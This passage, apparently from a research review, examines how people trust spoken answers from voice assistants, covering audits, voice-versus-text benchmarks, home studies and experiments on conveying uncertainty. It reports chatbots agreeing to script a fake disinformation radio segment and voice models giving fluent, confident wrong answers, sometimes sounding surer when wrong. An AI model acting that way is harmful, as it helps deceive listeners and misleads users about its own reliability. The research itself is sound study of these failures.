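An experiment could answer the question by giving some people spoken answers and others written ones, from the same system and in the same words. Half of each group would wait about 0.4 seconds, as with the quickest current voice assistants, and the other half about four seconds. Researchers would have to test the pace of speech separately. Each person should have the same delay throughout, since Efendić and colleagues found that people's reactions to a slow algorithm grew stronger with experience.

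Participants would ask the system questions from a list, and about 80% of its answers would be right, because people soon have reason to be suspicious when half of the answers are wrong, as in González and colleagues' experiment. After each answer they could accept it, reject it or check it, which would take perhaps 20 seconds, and they would earn or lose money depending on the result. The researchers would then calculate d′ and c for each condition. If fast speech makes errors harder to notice, d′ should be lowest among people who hear quick answers. If it only makes people more trusting, c should fall and d′ should stay the same.

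Such an experiment would have to be large. If each person judged 40 answers, eight of them wrong, and the share of errors accepted typically differed between people by about 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. That is how much one sentence of evidence changed the share of errors that González and colleagues' listeners accepted. Testing whether speed matters 6 points more for listeners than for readers would take four groups of about 600, or 2,400 people. Online recruitment makes that feasible, and Gurney and colleagues recruited 1,811 people for a single experiment.

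## Audits and field studies of voice assistants in use

In an experiment, researchers decide how many answers are wrong, but in everyday use the error rate depends on the product. People who believe everything a voice assistant tells them come to little harm if it is nearly always right. The harm from misplaced trust therefore depends on how often voice products give wrong answers, and on whether they do so more often than the written versions people could use instead.

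### False claims put to three voice products

Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, describe how NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on a large language model. The auditors tested each product on 20 false claims, five each from health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation, using three types of prompt for every claim. An innocent prompt asked whether the claim was true, a leading prompt assumed it was true and asked how or why it had happened, and a malign prompt asked for a script that presented it as fact.

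Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 of 60 tests, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none. Of these 27 failures, 19 came from malign prompts, on which one chatbot failed 45% of the time and the other 50% (the report contradicts itself about which did worse). The two chatbots failed in only eight of the 80 tests (10%) that used innocent or leading prompts, which someone might ask in good faith. Their overall failure rates of 23% and 22% are more than twice as high.

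The malign prompts also measure a different risk, that a chatbot will help a propagandist deceive others. Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice both agreed to produce a radio-style segment claiming that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort. The person who requests such a segment knows it is fake, and the people it deceives are those who hear the recording later. The result doesn't show that either chatbot would have misled someone who simply asked who had died in the fire.

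An Amazon vice-president told NewsGuard that Alexa+ draws on news from partners such as Reuters and the Associated Press, which may explain its perfect score. But NewsGuard tested only false claims and didn't count refusals as failures, so an assistant that declined to discuss the news at all would also have scored perfectly. Alexa+ did more than refuse, often explaining why a claim was false. Without any true claims, though, the audit couldn't measure how well the products distinguish true claims from false ones.

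NewsGuard did not give the same prompts to the written chatbots, so the audit can't show that voice is worse than text. It also predates GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

In an older audit with more ordinary questions, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) asked Alexa about topics trending on Google. *Users' perceptions of voice assistants (VAs)* (Bilal and Huang, 2025) reports that most of the answers were relevant, accurate and timely when Alexa understood the question, but 60.4% named no source. The missing sources probably would not have lowered listeners' trust, since Gaiser and Utz found that people believed a spoken answer without a source as readily as one from a public authority.

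### The same questions by voice and by text

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, put the same questions to 12 voice systems in speech and to text models. They selected 2,931 questions suited to speech from five existing tests and rewrote them so that a synthetic voice could read them clearly. The best text model, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, averaged 54.0% across the five subjects. OpenAI's GPT-realtime, a voice model that developers could build into their own products, averaged 11.3%, the best result for any voice system that did not pass the question to a text model.

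The table shows some of the results, with the time each system took to begin its answer.

| System | Time to begin | Competition mathematics | Factual questions | Average of five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low reasoning), text | 4.5 seconds | 74.8% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, text | 1.0 seconds | 10.4% | 37.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 2.7 seconds | 6.1% | 27.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | 26.7 seconds | 37.4% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
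| Gemini 2.5 Flash, voice | 0.9 seconds | 3.5% | 17.0% | 10.3% |

The questions were hard, so these scores don't show how often a voice assistant gets everyday questions wrong. The gap between voice and text is more informative, but much of it comes from comparing different generations of model. GPT-4o, an older text model, averaged only five points more than GPT-realtime, even though it could search the web and GPT-realtime could not. Lin and colleagues describe their results as a diagnosis of the systems on sale and say they can't isolate the effect of voice. Whatever the cause, people who talked to a voice model in 2025 instead of typing to the same company's best text model got far more wrong answers.

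Comparing the two Gemini models is fairer, since they belong to the same family and both could search the web. The voice version answered 17.0% of the factual questions correctly, and the text version 31.6%. The voice version began to answer about 30 times as quickly.

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the demands of live speech. A text model can try several approaches and correct itself before it shows an answer. A voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. This should matter most for problems with many steps, and the gap was much wider in mathematics than on factual questions. The explanation works less well for factual questions, because GPT-5 answered 49.5% of them correctly when it spent 36 seconds reasoning and 48.3% when it spent 4.5 seconds. Answering a question such as who won a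 battle depends on knowing the fact or looking it up, so a longer wait helps little.

The researchers also argue that extra thinking time does not fix voice models' poor performance. One model, Audio Flamingo 3, took 15 seconds in its "thinking" mode instead of 2.4, and its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. But a model that gets almost everything wrong is a poor test of whether time helps, and better models might well benefit from it.

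Accuracy scores penalize "I don't know" and a confident mistake equally, but only the mistake can mislead a listener. Lin and colleagues sorted the errors and found that GPT-realtime and the Gemini voice model were less likely than the average system to stray from the question or finish without an answer. When these two models failed, they tended to give fluent, complete answers that were incorrect.

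### What OpenAI discloses about its voice models

Journalists and users have explained the weakness of ChatGPT's voice answers in different ways. *I compared ChatGPT's voice vs text modes side-by-side*, a Tom's Guide article, compared replies to three prompts in both modes and found the spoken ones warmer but shorter and less detailed, which it attributed to the same model having a different personality. Willison (2026), a blogger who had early access to GPT-Live, wrote that the previous voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model whose knowledge stopped in 2024.

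OpenAI's documents fit Willison's account better. The July announcement of GPT-Live does not name the model behind the previous voice mode, Advanced Voice Mode, but it presents access to OpenAI's latest models as new. The older Standard mode, which turned speech into text and back, could use a recent text model. OpenAI's example of a Standard mode conversation ran on GPT-5.5 Instant, though the company describes the mode's responses as slow and stilted. Until July 2026, ChatGPT users apparently had to choose between faster conversation and a more recent model.

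GPT-Live partly avoids that choice by passing harder questions to a text model while it keeps talking. But the text model also has to respond quickly. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", and list reasoning effort and output length limits among the settings they adjusted for speed. At launch, paying users could choose between Instant, Medium and High reasoning. Free users got a smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini, which could pass questions only to GPT-5.5 Instant.

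Developers who build their own voice products face the same decision. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests pairing the voice with a cheaper model for routine jobs such as scheduling, and with the more capable GPT-6 Astra for complex customer problems. Its sample code tells the model that does the work to reply "in two short spoken sentences". If the first sentence gives the answer and the second gives evidence, the reply matches the format in which González and colleagues' listeners did as well as readers.

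The new arrangement has made ChatGPT's voice far more accurate. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-Live-1 at its High setting scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. It scored 75.2% on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-realtime had scored 0.8% on the questions that Lin and colleagues took from BrowseComp, so the weakness they measured in 2025 seems to have lasted in ChatGPT until the summer of 2026.

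These scores don't show how much of the gap between voice and text remains, because OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with the voice mode it replaced. They also apply to the High setting, which free users did not have at launch. GPT-Live itself determines when to pass a question to the better model, so it can answer a simple-sounding question, such as the year of a treaty, incorrectly without using that model.

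Passing answers from a reasoning model to a speaking model can add mistakes. Lin and colleagues built a system called LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model spoke the results. It did much better than ordinary voice models, but it scored 59.1% in mathematics, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 alone. The speaking model introduced contradictions and unsupported facts when it put GPT-5's results into speech. GPT-Live may do this less, since its two models share the context of the conversation.

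The older results apply to fewer and fewer users. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live, and that OpenAI will retire the Advanced and Standard modes on 11 December 2026. Advanced Voice Mode will remain available for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can do both.

### Four weeks in 15 homes

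Tests like these use clear recordings and well-formed questions. To see what happens at home, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes for four weeks. The 19 residents were aged 66 to 94. A recorder switched on when the speaker's light did and ran for ten seconds after the light went out, capturing people's reactions to the answers, which Amazon's logs leave out.

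The researchers collected 2,552 exchanges, and 632 of them (about 25%) contained an error. In 204 of these, the largest group, Alexa recognized the words correctly but misinterpreted the request. In another 130, it said it couldn't help. In most of the rest, Alexa failed to hear the request or the user made a mistake, such as calling the device "Alexis". Alexa failed more often on questions than on other requests; it failed on 43% of the 414 questions and on 24 of the 43 about health.

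People noticed about 80% of the breakdowns, judging by what they said or did next. They usually repeated or rephrased the request. They seldom complained, and reacted aloud to only 14% of errors, most often by saying "no" or interrupting. Counting a failed request and all its retries as one problem, there were 346. People dropped 108 of these without a second attempt, solved 107 on the first retry, and solved 160 (46%) in total. The assistant itself tried to fix fewer than 5% of the errors, though it succeeded more often when it did.

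The error rate did not improve with practice, staying between 20% and 30% every week. Even so, 12 of the 15 households chose to keep the speaker at the end rather than take $50, its market price, presumably because a failed request for music wasted only a few seconds.

One participant asked what kind of cancer the latest literature from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) linked to aspartame, an artificial sweetener. Alexa replied with a general account from the Mayo Clinic of how cancer starts, and the participant called it "a circular idiot". The answer clearly didn't fit the question. If Alexa had named a type of cancer instead, the answer would have sounded plausible, and the participant could not have told from it alone whether the FDA had said so.

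For the last two weeks, participants could also talk to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) through the same speaker, but people in only four homes tried it. Mahmood and colleagues count 69% of these exchanges as successful, compared with 57% of ordinary questions to Alexa. Their error categories cover user mistakes and failures to hear or handle the request, but not false answers that fit the question, so an exchange could count as successful even if ChatGPT's answer was wrong.

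### How trust falls and recovers

Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, asked which failures people mind most. They collected 199 examples of failures from 107 voice assistant users, interviewed 12 people, and then surveyed 268 others. Each respondent read 12 short accounts of failures and, for each, rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that an assistant that had made that mistake could generally respond accurately.

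| What the assistant did | Example | Confidence in its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | Gave the age of a whisky company instead of a fighter with the same name | 62.6 |
| Switched on uninvited | Joined in a conference call | 57.9 |
| Responded too late | Still hadn't found a route when the driver asked again | 49.3 |
| Gave wrong information or did the wrong thing | Said a restaurant was open until 1am when it closed at 11:30pm | 44.0 |
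| Misheard a word | Gave the weather for Marietta, Georgia, instead of Murrieta, California | 42.3 |
| Ignored the user | Did not react to a request for a timer | 41.2 |
| Kept listening after the user had finished | Waited so long that the user switched off the lights by hand | 38.5 |

People rated an assistant that kept listening slightly lower than one that gave wrong information. Baughan and colleagues suggest that failures do the most damage when users feel they have wasted their time. A late response reduced confidence less than a false one, which is mild evidence that people don't simply prefer speed. On a separate rating, wrong information did the most damage to people's confidence that the assistant would not harm them.

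The survey ranks the failures but can't show how far trust fell after each one, because participants didn't rate an error-free assistant. Participants were also frequent users, who are probably more forgiving than others, and they judged imagined events.

In the interviews, people said that after a real failure they usually stopped using voice for that task, kept using it for others, and tried the task again later. One participant, whose assistant had picked the wrong contact, dialled by hand a few times and then went back to voice when walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another had trouble shopping for a sweater by voice and used the assistant for groceries instead. Simple tasks such as playing music helped people regain their trust.

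Playing the right song ten times is good evidence that an assistant can recognise requests and find music, but little evidence that it answers factual questions accurately. The same assistant may still give the wrong closing time for a restaurant. People's trust does vary between some tasks. In a survey, participants who had read about assistants' failures rated their trust in an assistant to play a song at 3.29 out of 5, to text a colleague at 2.34 and to transfer money at 1.56. The survey did not ask about trusting it to answer a factual question.

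### What students think makes an assistant accurate

Bilal and Huang surveyed students at an American university between November 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They considered only 150 of the 632 responses valid. Almost all of these students had Apple's Siri, and they used a voice assistant about 15 times a week on average. More than two-thirds said they highly trusted the accuracy of the assistant's information.

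Their reasons were often poor. One student wrote that Siri "cannot relay incorrect information to me" because it had access to the internet, and Bilal and Huang say that most participants had similar misconceptions. Others had better reasons. One student asked only about the weather and knew which weather service supplied the answer. Students who thought their assistant more intelligent also trusted its accuracy more (the correlation was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the survey can't show which belief came first.

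When Bilal and Huang asked the students about their worst experiences, 36% described an assistant carrying out a request wrongly, such as calling a friend named John instead of a brother named Josh. Another 25% said it had misunderstood them, and 20% said it had given irrelevant information, such as the weather in the wrong city. Mahmood and colleagues recorded the same kinds of failure in people's homes. Students could not have reported a false answer if they never found out it was false.

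### Errors that users don't notice

Users usually notice immediately when an assistant mishears them, but they discover that a plausible answer is false only if they check it or act on it. The person who asked about the restaurant learned its actual closing time by driving there.

Surveys and interviews can't uncover false facts that people never discover, because people can report only what they noticed. Recordings could reveal these errors if someone checked each answer. Mahmood and colleagues judged whether Alexa had understood and done what the person wanted, which a listener can usually tell from the recording. Their 80% figure is therefore how often people notice a breakdown in the conversation, and people could notice a far smaller share of false facts.

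This may distort what users learn from experience. Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 questions, and it misunderstands 20 of them and gives plausible wrong answers to another 10. If the user notices 80% of the misunderstandings but only 5% of the false facts, they notice 16 or 17 errors. If a better speech system then cuts the misunderstandings to five, the user notices only four or five errors and may reasonably conclude that the assistant has become far more reliable, although it gives as many false facts as before. These figures are invented, but voice assistants have been changing in this direction. An older Alexa often said it couldn't help, while the voice models that Lin and colleagues tested usually completed an answer whether or not it was right.

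Baughan and colleagues cite two earlier surveys, by Nasirian and colleagues (2017) and Lee and colleagues (2021), in which the quality of the interaction affected users' trust in assistants but the quality of the information did not. People can judge whether an assistant responds promptly and competently, but often can't judge whether its facts are right. If trust depends on what they can observe, a smoother voice will raise trust even when accuracy stays the same.

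Mahmood and colleagues propose that assistants should listen to users' reactions for signs that something has gone wrong, but current systems might miss many of these signs. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) reproduces a summary by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou of tests on four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. All four acted on callers' words and ignored their tone, for example by approving bank transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices, although three could reliably identify the emotion when asked. If the systems treat doubt the same way, a user who responds to a strange answer with a sceptical "okay" will probably hear the assistant carry on. Even an assistant that responded well to doubt could catch only the errors that had already made the user doubtful.

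Researchers could measure unnoticed errors by checking every factual answer in a set of home recordings against reliable sources and asking users a day later what they remembered and whether they had believed it. Checking the answers to 414 questions, the number in Mahmood and colleagues' study, would take one person a few weeks at most. This would show how often assistants wrongly answer the questions people really ask, and what share of the false answers users catch.

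## Experiments on signalling uncertainty through speech

Listeners usually can't tell that a plausible spoken answer is false, so it would help if the assistant signalled which of its answers are doubtful. This is fairly easy on a screen, where a chatbot can put a confidence score beside its answer, shade a doubtful word or link to a source, and the reader can look at these for as long as they like. A voice assistant has only one stream of sound, so any warning takes up listening time, and most listeners will hear it once, often while doing something else.

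Suppose someone asks how often they can take a medicine, and the assistant is 60% sure that the answer is every eight hours. The table shows seven ways to convey this uncertainty and the time each one adds when spoken at 150 words a minute.

| Signal | What the listener hears | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | "You can take it every eight hours." | None |
| Delivery | The same words, with a short pause before "eight hours", which the voice says slowly and at a lower pitch | Under 1 second |
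| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think you can take it every eight hours." | About 2 seconds |
| Probability | "You can take it every eight hours. I'm about 60 percent sure of that." | About 3 seconds |
| Sound | A low tone, then the usual sentence | Under 1 second |
| Source | "According to a post on a health forum, you can take it every eight hours." | About 3 seconds |
| Advice | "I think it's every eight hours, but check the label before you take any." | About 3 seconds |
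| Second channel | "I think it's every eight hours. I've sent the leaflet to your phone." | About 2 seconds |

### Where the 60% comes from

Nearly all of these signals depend on the system having a usable estimate of its own uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways to get one. Developers can look at the probability the model gave each word, ask the model how confident it is, or have it answer the question several times and see how often the answers agree. If it answers "eight hours" in six tries out of ten, developers might call it 60% sure. Ten tries take more computing than one and may take longer, which is awkward for a voice system that has to start talking almost at once.

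A confidence estimate is only useful if it rises and falls with accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial language models and found calibration errors of up to 44%, so a model might say it is 90% sure of answers that are right only 46% of the time. The match between the models' accuracy and their use of confident or doubtful words varied even more. At best it was perfect, and at worst the models sounded surer when they were wrong. The paper also cites a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from a passage. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

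There is less evidence from 2026. Villavicencio and colleagues showed people the confidence estimates of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They deliberately kept the inaccurate estimates, because current methods are often overconfident about wrong answers. The estimates did not help people answer more accurately. GPT-4o mini was already old by then, so this result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Ulmer and colleagues found such large differences between models that a company would have to measure its own system anyway.

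Calibration alone doesn't tell listeners which answers to doubt. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and always says it is 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, but it expresses the same confidence in its right and wrong answers. The assistant's speech also has to convey its confidence, so in a product such as GPT-Live, where one model reasons and another talks, the reasoning model would have to pass on its confidence along with its answer.

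### Pace, pauses and pitch

People who are unsure tend to hesitate and raise their pitch, and designers could have a synthetic voice do something similar. In the paper mentioned earlier for its review of research on confident voices, Stokes and colleagues also tested whether an uncertain manner of speaking changes what listeners decide.

Participants ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 12 nights. Each night they got a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $3,000 if the roads froze, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least a third. Participants earned a real bonus of 5 cents for every $1,000 left at the end. They got the forecasts as a graph, as text or as speech from Google's synthesizer.

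In the doubtful version of the speech, the voice paused for 0.2 seconds before each number. It slowed to 65% of normal speed for numbers and 70% for words such as "might", and lowered its pitch by 5% for both. The script also contained more hedges. Stokes and colleagues chose these settings after pilot studies in which people ranked recordings by how vague they seemed. A question-like rise in pitch was the clearest sign of vagueness, followed by a delay. Average pitch was a weak sign, and 55% of people in the first pilot ranked a 10% change in pitch the same as no change.

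In the first experiment, with 109 people, listeners took bigger risks than people who saw the graph. Stokes and colleagues report the temperature at which each group was equally likely to salt or not. If the forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, as they roughly did, that temperature meant about a 32% chance of freezing for people who saw the plain graph, which is almost exactly right. It meant about 39% for readers of the plain text and about 53% for listeners to the plain speech. Yet listeners trusted the forecasts most. Their ratings, which combined usefulness, clarity and accuracy, were 9 to 17% higher than readers' and 6 to 14% higher than those of people who saw the graph.

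The doubtful version did not reliably change any of these results. A second experiment, with 396 people, tested five levels of doubt for each kind of forecast. The spoken forecasts ranged from plain words in a plain voice to hedged words with pauses, slower speech and a question-like ending. Listeners' decisions, confidence and trust were much the same at every level. People again trusted speech more than the graph, but this time listeners did not take more risks than anyone else.

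The manner of speaking may have made no difference because the words already gave the probabilities, such as the range with a 50% chance of containing the lowest temperature. The doubtful delivery was also unrelated to how uncertain each forecast was, so listeners couldn't have used it to tell risky nights from safe ones. A hesitant voice apparently doesn't make people more careful in general, but the experiments didn't test whether people would learn from a voice that hesitated only when the forecast was more uncertain. The uncertainty was also about the weather, and people may respond differently to doubt about whether the speaker has its facts right.

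In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) checked whether their earlier results came from one particular voice. They played 218 people the doubtful version in one of six American voices from Microsoft, or gave them text or a graph. The listeners and readers also saw a graph without its temperature scale. Listeners again made more risky decisions than people who had the full graph, and also more overcautious ones. Yet they were surer of their decisions than readers, at 85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100. The voice's pitch, pace and gender did not affect the quality of the decisions.

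The extra trust in speech did not recur. Listeners gave the forecasts 6.7 out of 10, readers 6.3 and people with the full graph 6.1, which is no reliable difference. If the researchers split people evenly between the eight conditions, only about 27 read the text, so they could easily have missed a small effect. (The paper says that it used the settings of the earlier one, but it swaps two of them, giving 70% speed for numbers and 65% for hedges. Anyone copying the settings should probably try both.)

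A more basic problem with the medicine example is that listeners may mistake signs of uncertainty for emphasis. Stokes and colleagues lowered the pitch because a raised pitch usually marks emphasis, and they acknowledge that other signs of uncertainty can mark emphasis too. A voice that pauses and then says "eight hours" slowly may sound like a pharmacist making sure the patient remembers. Delivery adds almost no listening time, but it is the signal most likely to convey the opposite of what the designer meant.

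### Hedges in words

Hedges are harder to mistake for emphasis than prosody is, and Becker and colleagues' review found that words make a synthetic voice sound more uncertain than prosody does. The best experiment on how hedges affect users tested text. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see a search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, a random half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" instead of "Yes" or "No". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

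People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI search engine 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges, and they got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers did best, with 74.2% right, though the AI was wrong half of the time, which is unusually often.

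Kim and colleagues also report results separately for right and wrong answers, so we can calculate d′ and c. Here, "accepted" means the person's final answer matched the search engine's.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
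| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, a hedge made people stricter about the answer that carried it. It did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as expected, since the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Surprisingly, both groups that saw hedges were better at this than the group that saw none, even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps an assistant that sometimes expresses doubt leads people to check more in general. The comparison between groups is rough, though, because the percentages come from several statistical models.

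Hedges should work better if they appear only on wrong answers. If people had reacted in the same way to first-person hedges placed like this, d′ would have been about 1.47, but they would still have accepted 48% of the wrong answers.

Much of this may not apply to smart speakers. The hedge was written and appeared beside links, and several participants said it prompted them to follow the links or run their own search. Someone listening to a smart speaker has no links to click. However, listeners can't skip a hedge the way readers can. In the experiments by Gurney and colleagues, people were more put off by missing information when they heard an assistant say it was missing than when they read it.

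Hedges are also vague. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people take "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. They take it to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious, for example when a side effect is deafness rather than insomnia. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said that it couldn't find or understand the answer, but a few misread the motive and thought that it wanted to avoid blame.

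Companies have a reason to leave hedges out, because people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges). Companies that want more acceptance also have a reason to add statements of confidence. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a closing sentence that expressed confidence raised acceptance to 96%, from 91% with no comment on certainty.

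### Spoken probabilities

A numerical confidence score is less vague than "possible", and it lets listeners weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do them. In a 2020 study by González and colleagues, hearing a confidence score helped listeners decide which answers to accept. Later experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, show a side effect.

*Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Coram, Divis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with VAL, a simulated voice assistant for inspectors who check that nobody has tampered with nuclear material. Inspectors put numbered seals on containers and later look for scratches. In the experiment, 158 members of the public looked at pictures of 75 seals while VAL told them whether each one showed signs of tampering. VAL was right about tampering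 80% of the time. It also misread some seals' numbers, and participants were supposed to catch those errors as well.

When VAL announced signs of tampering, some participants also heard its confidence level, given in words ("medium confidence"), as a rounded percentage such as 65%, or as a more precise one such as 64.9%. Of VAL's 30 warnings, 20 were right, so figures of about 65% were close to its accuracy.

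People followed VAL in about a third of the trials in which it was wrong about tampering. Those who heard its confidence did so less often and spent less time on false alarms. This is another case in which behaviour changed but ratings of trust did not. Whether VAL gave its confidence in words or to a tenth of a percent made no significant difference, and most people preferred words or round numbers.

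But people who heard VAL's confidence overlooked wrong seal numbers more often. VAL did not state its confidence in the trials with a wrong number, so hearing it in other trials must have drawn their attention away from checking the number. The same could happen with the medicine. Someone thinking about "60 percent sure" may not notice that the assistant misheard the name and is talking about a different drug.

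Precise numbers can also mislead. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people take round numbers as approximations and a figure like 52% as exact, a precision few models could justify. Some listeners are also not good with numbers, and those who are may still not act on them. The people who heard Stokes and colleagues' forecasts were told the chances of ice explicitly, but they waited for roughly even odds before acting, when a one-in-three chance should have been enough.

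### Tones and named sources

A short tone before a doubtful answer would be quick and need no translation. The closest evidence comes from Maslych and colleagues' study of virtual characters, in which a processing sound came with an icon that two participants at first mistook for an error sign. A tone for doubt would have the same problem until people learned its meaning, and if it sounded only a few times a week they might never learn it. A tone also can't convey what is in doubt, such as the medicine's name, dose or interval.

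Naming the source leaves listeners to judge how reliable the answer is. Gaiser and Utz's results suggest that saying the eight hours come from a health forum would make people warier, but leaving the source out wouldn't.

However, naming a source does not show how confident the assistant is. An assistant may be only 60% sure because it found two official leaflets for different strengths of the same medicine. Saying "according to the official leaflet" would be true, but it would make the answer sound safe.

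VAL's explanations had a similar effect. In a second experiment, with 237 people, VAL told some of them where on the seal it had detected the scratches, such as "the front lower left". These people trusted VAL slightly more and thought it more reliable, but Coram and colleagues do not report that they followed fewer of its mistakes. They also missed more wrong seal numbers. Explaining an answer seems to increase people's trust more than it helps them judge when to trust.

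### Advice to check or repeat

The assistant can also tell listeners what to do when its confidence is low. Howell, Divis and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Sandia, report two experiments in *Second Chances*. In the first, people again judged whether somebody had tampered with a seal. When VAL's confidence was low, it suggested that some participants repeat the measurement, required others to repeat it, and did neither for the rest.

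People who heard suggestions trusted VAL more. They were also more accurate on seals that VAL had correctly reported as untouched, and spent longer on its false alarms. The accuracy gain is useful, but it does not show that people became better at catching VAL's mistakes.

The second experiment is closer than the first to using a home voice assistant. In the first task, people could see the seals and could mostly have managed without VAL, as Gastelum and colleagues explain in an earlier account of the project. In the second, VAL read out a measurement of nuclear material, and the listener compared it with an on-screen list of declared values. Listeners only heard the measurement, so they could not check it by eye.

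*Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people could never ask for a new measurement in one condition and always could in another. In a third, VAL suggested one if the value was close to the edge of the acceptable range or far outside it. Howell and colleagues report that most people trusted VAL equally in every condition, and that those who noticed a difference preferred the suggestions. People also responded faster and complied more often when VAL recommended measuring again.

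That compliance with suggestions to check is probably the most encouraging result on conveying doubt by voice. Users left to themselves check mostly out of habit, as Yazan and colleagues found with text, but a suggestion can direct their checking to the cases that need it. Suggesting a check also seems better than requiring one. Gastelum and colleagues observed that people preferred having the option to being obliged, even when they behaved the same way.

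Unlike a detector, which produces new evidence when it measures a container again, a language model asked the same question again may well repeat its mistake. Asking "Shall I repeat that?" helps if the kitchen was noisy or the assistant misheard the name of the drug. It doesn't correct a factual error in the model, so the listener then needs an independent source, such as the label or a pharmacist.

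Good advice also takes the stakes into account. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the effort or expense of checking. In the road salt example, a one-in-three chance of losing $3,000 justifies spending up to $1,000. If taking the medicine too often is 100 times as bad as the bother of reading a label, the label is worth reading whenever the chance of error is above 1%. An assistant should therefore send the listener to the label whether it is 60% or 95% sure. If the question is when a film came out, 60% may be fine with no warning.

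A percentage suits questions where only the listener knows what is at stake, and advice suits questions where the stakes are obvious, such as how often to take a medicine. An assistant could say "I think it's every eight hours, but check the label" in about five seconds, and the listener wouldn't have to do any arithmetic. Advice loses its value if it comes with every answer. The chatbots people use already carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers regardless.

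### A phone screen as a second channel

A voice assistant could give the short answer aloud and send the details to the listener's phone to read at their own pace. This should help most with long evidence, which participants in González and colleagues' study used better when they could read it.

What appears on the screen matters. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people difficult medical questions, with written answers from a language model. One group saw a single bar showing how uncertain the whole answer was. Another saw a diagram of the answer's separate claims, each with its own uncertainty. A third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no indication of uncertainty.

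More detailed displays of uncertainty did not make people more careful. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no display (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw the diagram of claims were less likely to follow the model's links (31.8% against 55.7%) or to search the web (24.7% against 34.2%). The single bar had no reliable effect on agreement or checking, though it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, with no reliable difference between groups.

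The diagram may have seemed so thorough that people felt no need to check. If so, a detailed breakdown on a phone could stop people from going to the medicine cabinet when it was meant to send them there, and a photograph of the label or the official leaflet would be safer. The overconfident estimates may also have contributed to the result, and estimates from a better model might help more.

The experiment is also relevant to speech, because a spoken hedge usually covers the whole answer, like the single bar. An assistant could instead give a confidence number for each claim, but at three seconds per claim this would add 12 seconds to a four-claim answer, and the listener would have to remember which number went with which claim. It would be more practical to mention only the least certain claim, for example by saying "I'm sure about the dose, but not about the eight hours," though none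 of these experiments tested this.

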